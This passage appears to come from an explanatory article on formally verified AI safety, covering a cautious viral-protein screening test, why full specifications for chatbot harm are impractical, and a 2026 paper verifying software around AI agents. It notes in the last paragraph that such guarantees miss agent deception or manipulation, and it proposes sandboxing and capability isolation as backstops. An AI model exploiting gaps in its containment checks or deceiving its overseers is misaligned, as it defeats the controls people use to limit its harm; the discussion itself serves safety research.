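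For biological risks, the post suggests a deliberately cautious test to guarantee that a virus cannot infect people. A computer would check whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell through any of the proteins on the cell's surface. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, but it would replace a vague harm with something scientists can model. It would not cover a DNA sequence that codes for a toxin, which can hurt people without any virus entering a cell. Someone would have to anticipate that hazard and write a separate rule for it.

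Even the proponents see little prospect of a full specification for conversation. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* explains that a rule against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, because the harm depends on facts about the listener's life. A rule against advice that the AI *believes* to be harmful would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. The reply to critics concedes that the approach is not promising for chatbots and recommends it for areas with well-understood science, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

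*Containment Verification* (2026), which verifies the software around an AI agent, has a similar limit. Its guarantees cover properties of the agent's actions, their arguments and the state of the system, but not deception or manipulation, which depend on what the agent's words mean. For high-stakes uses, the paper recommends adding a sandbox and isolating the agent's capabilities. These measures can limit the damage from hazards missing from the specification. For example, an agent without access to a payment system cannot misuse it, even if no rule forbids the misuse.
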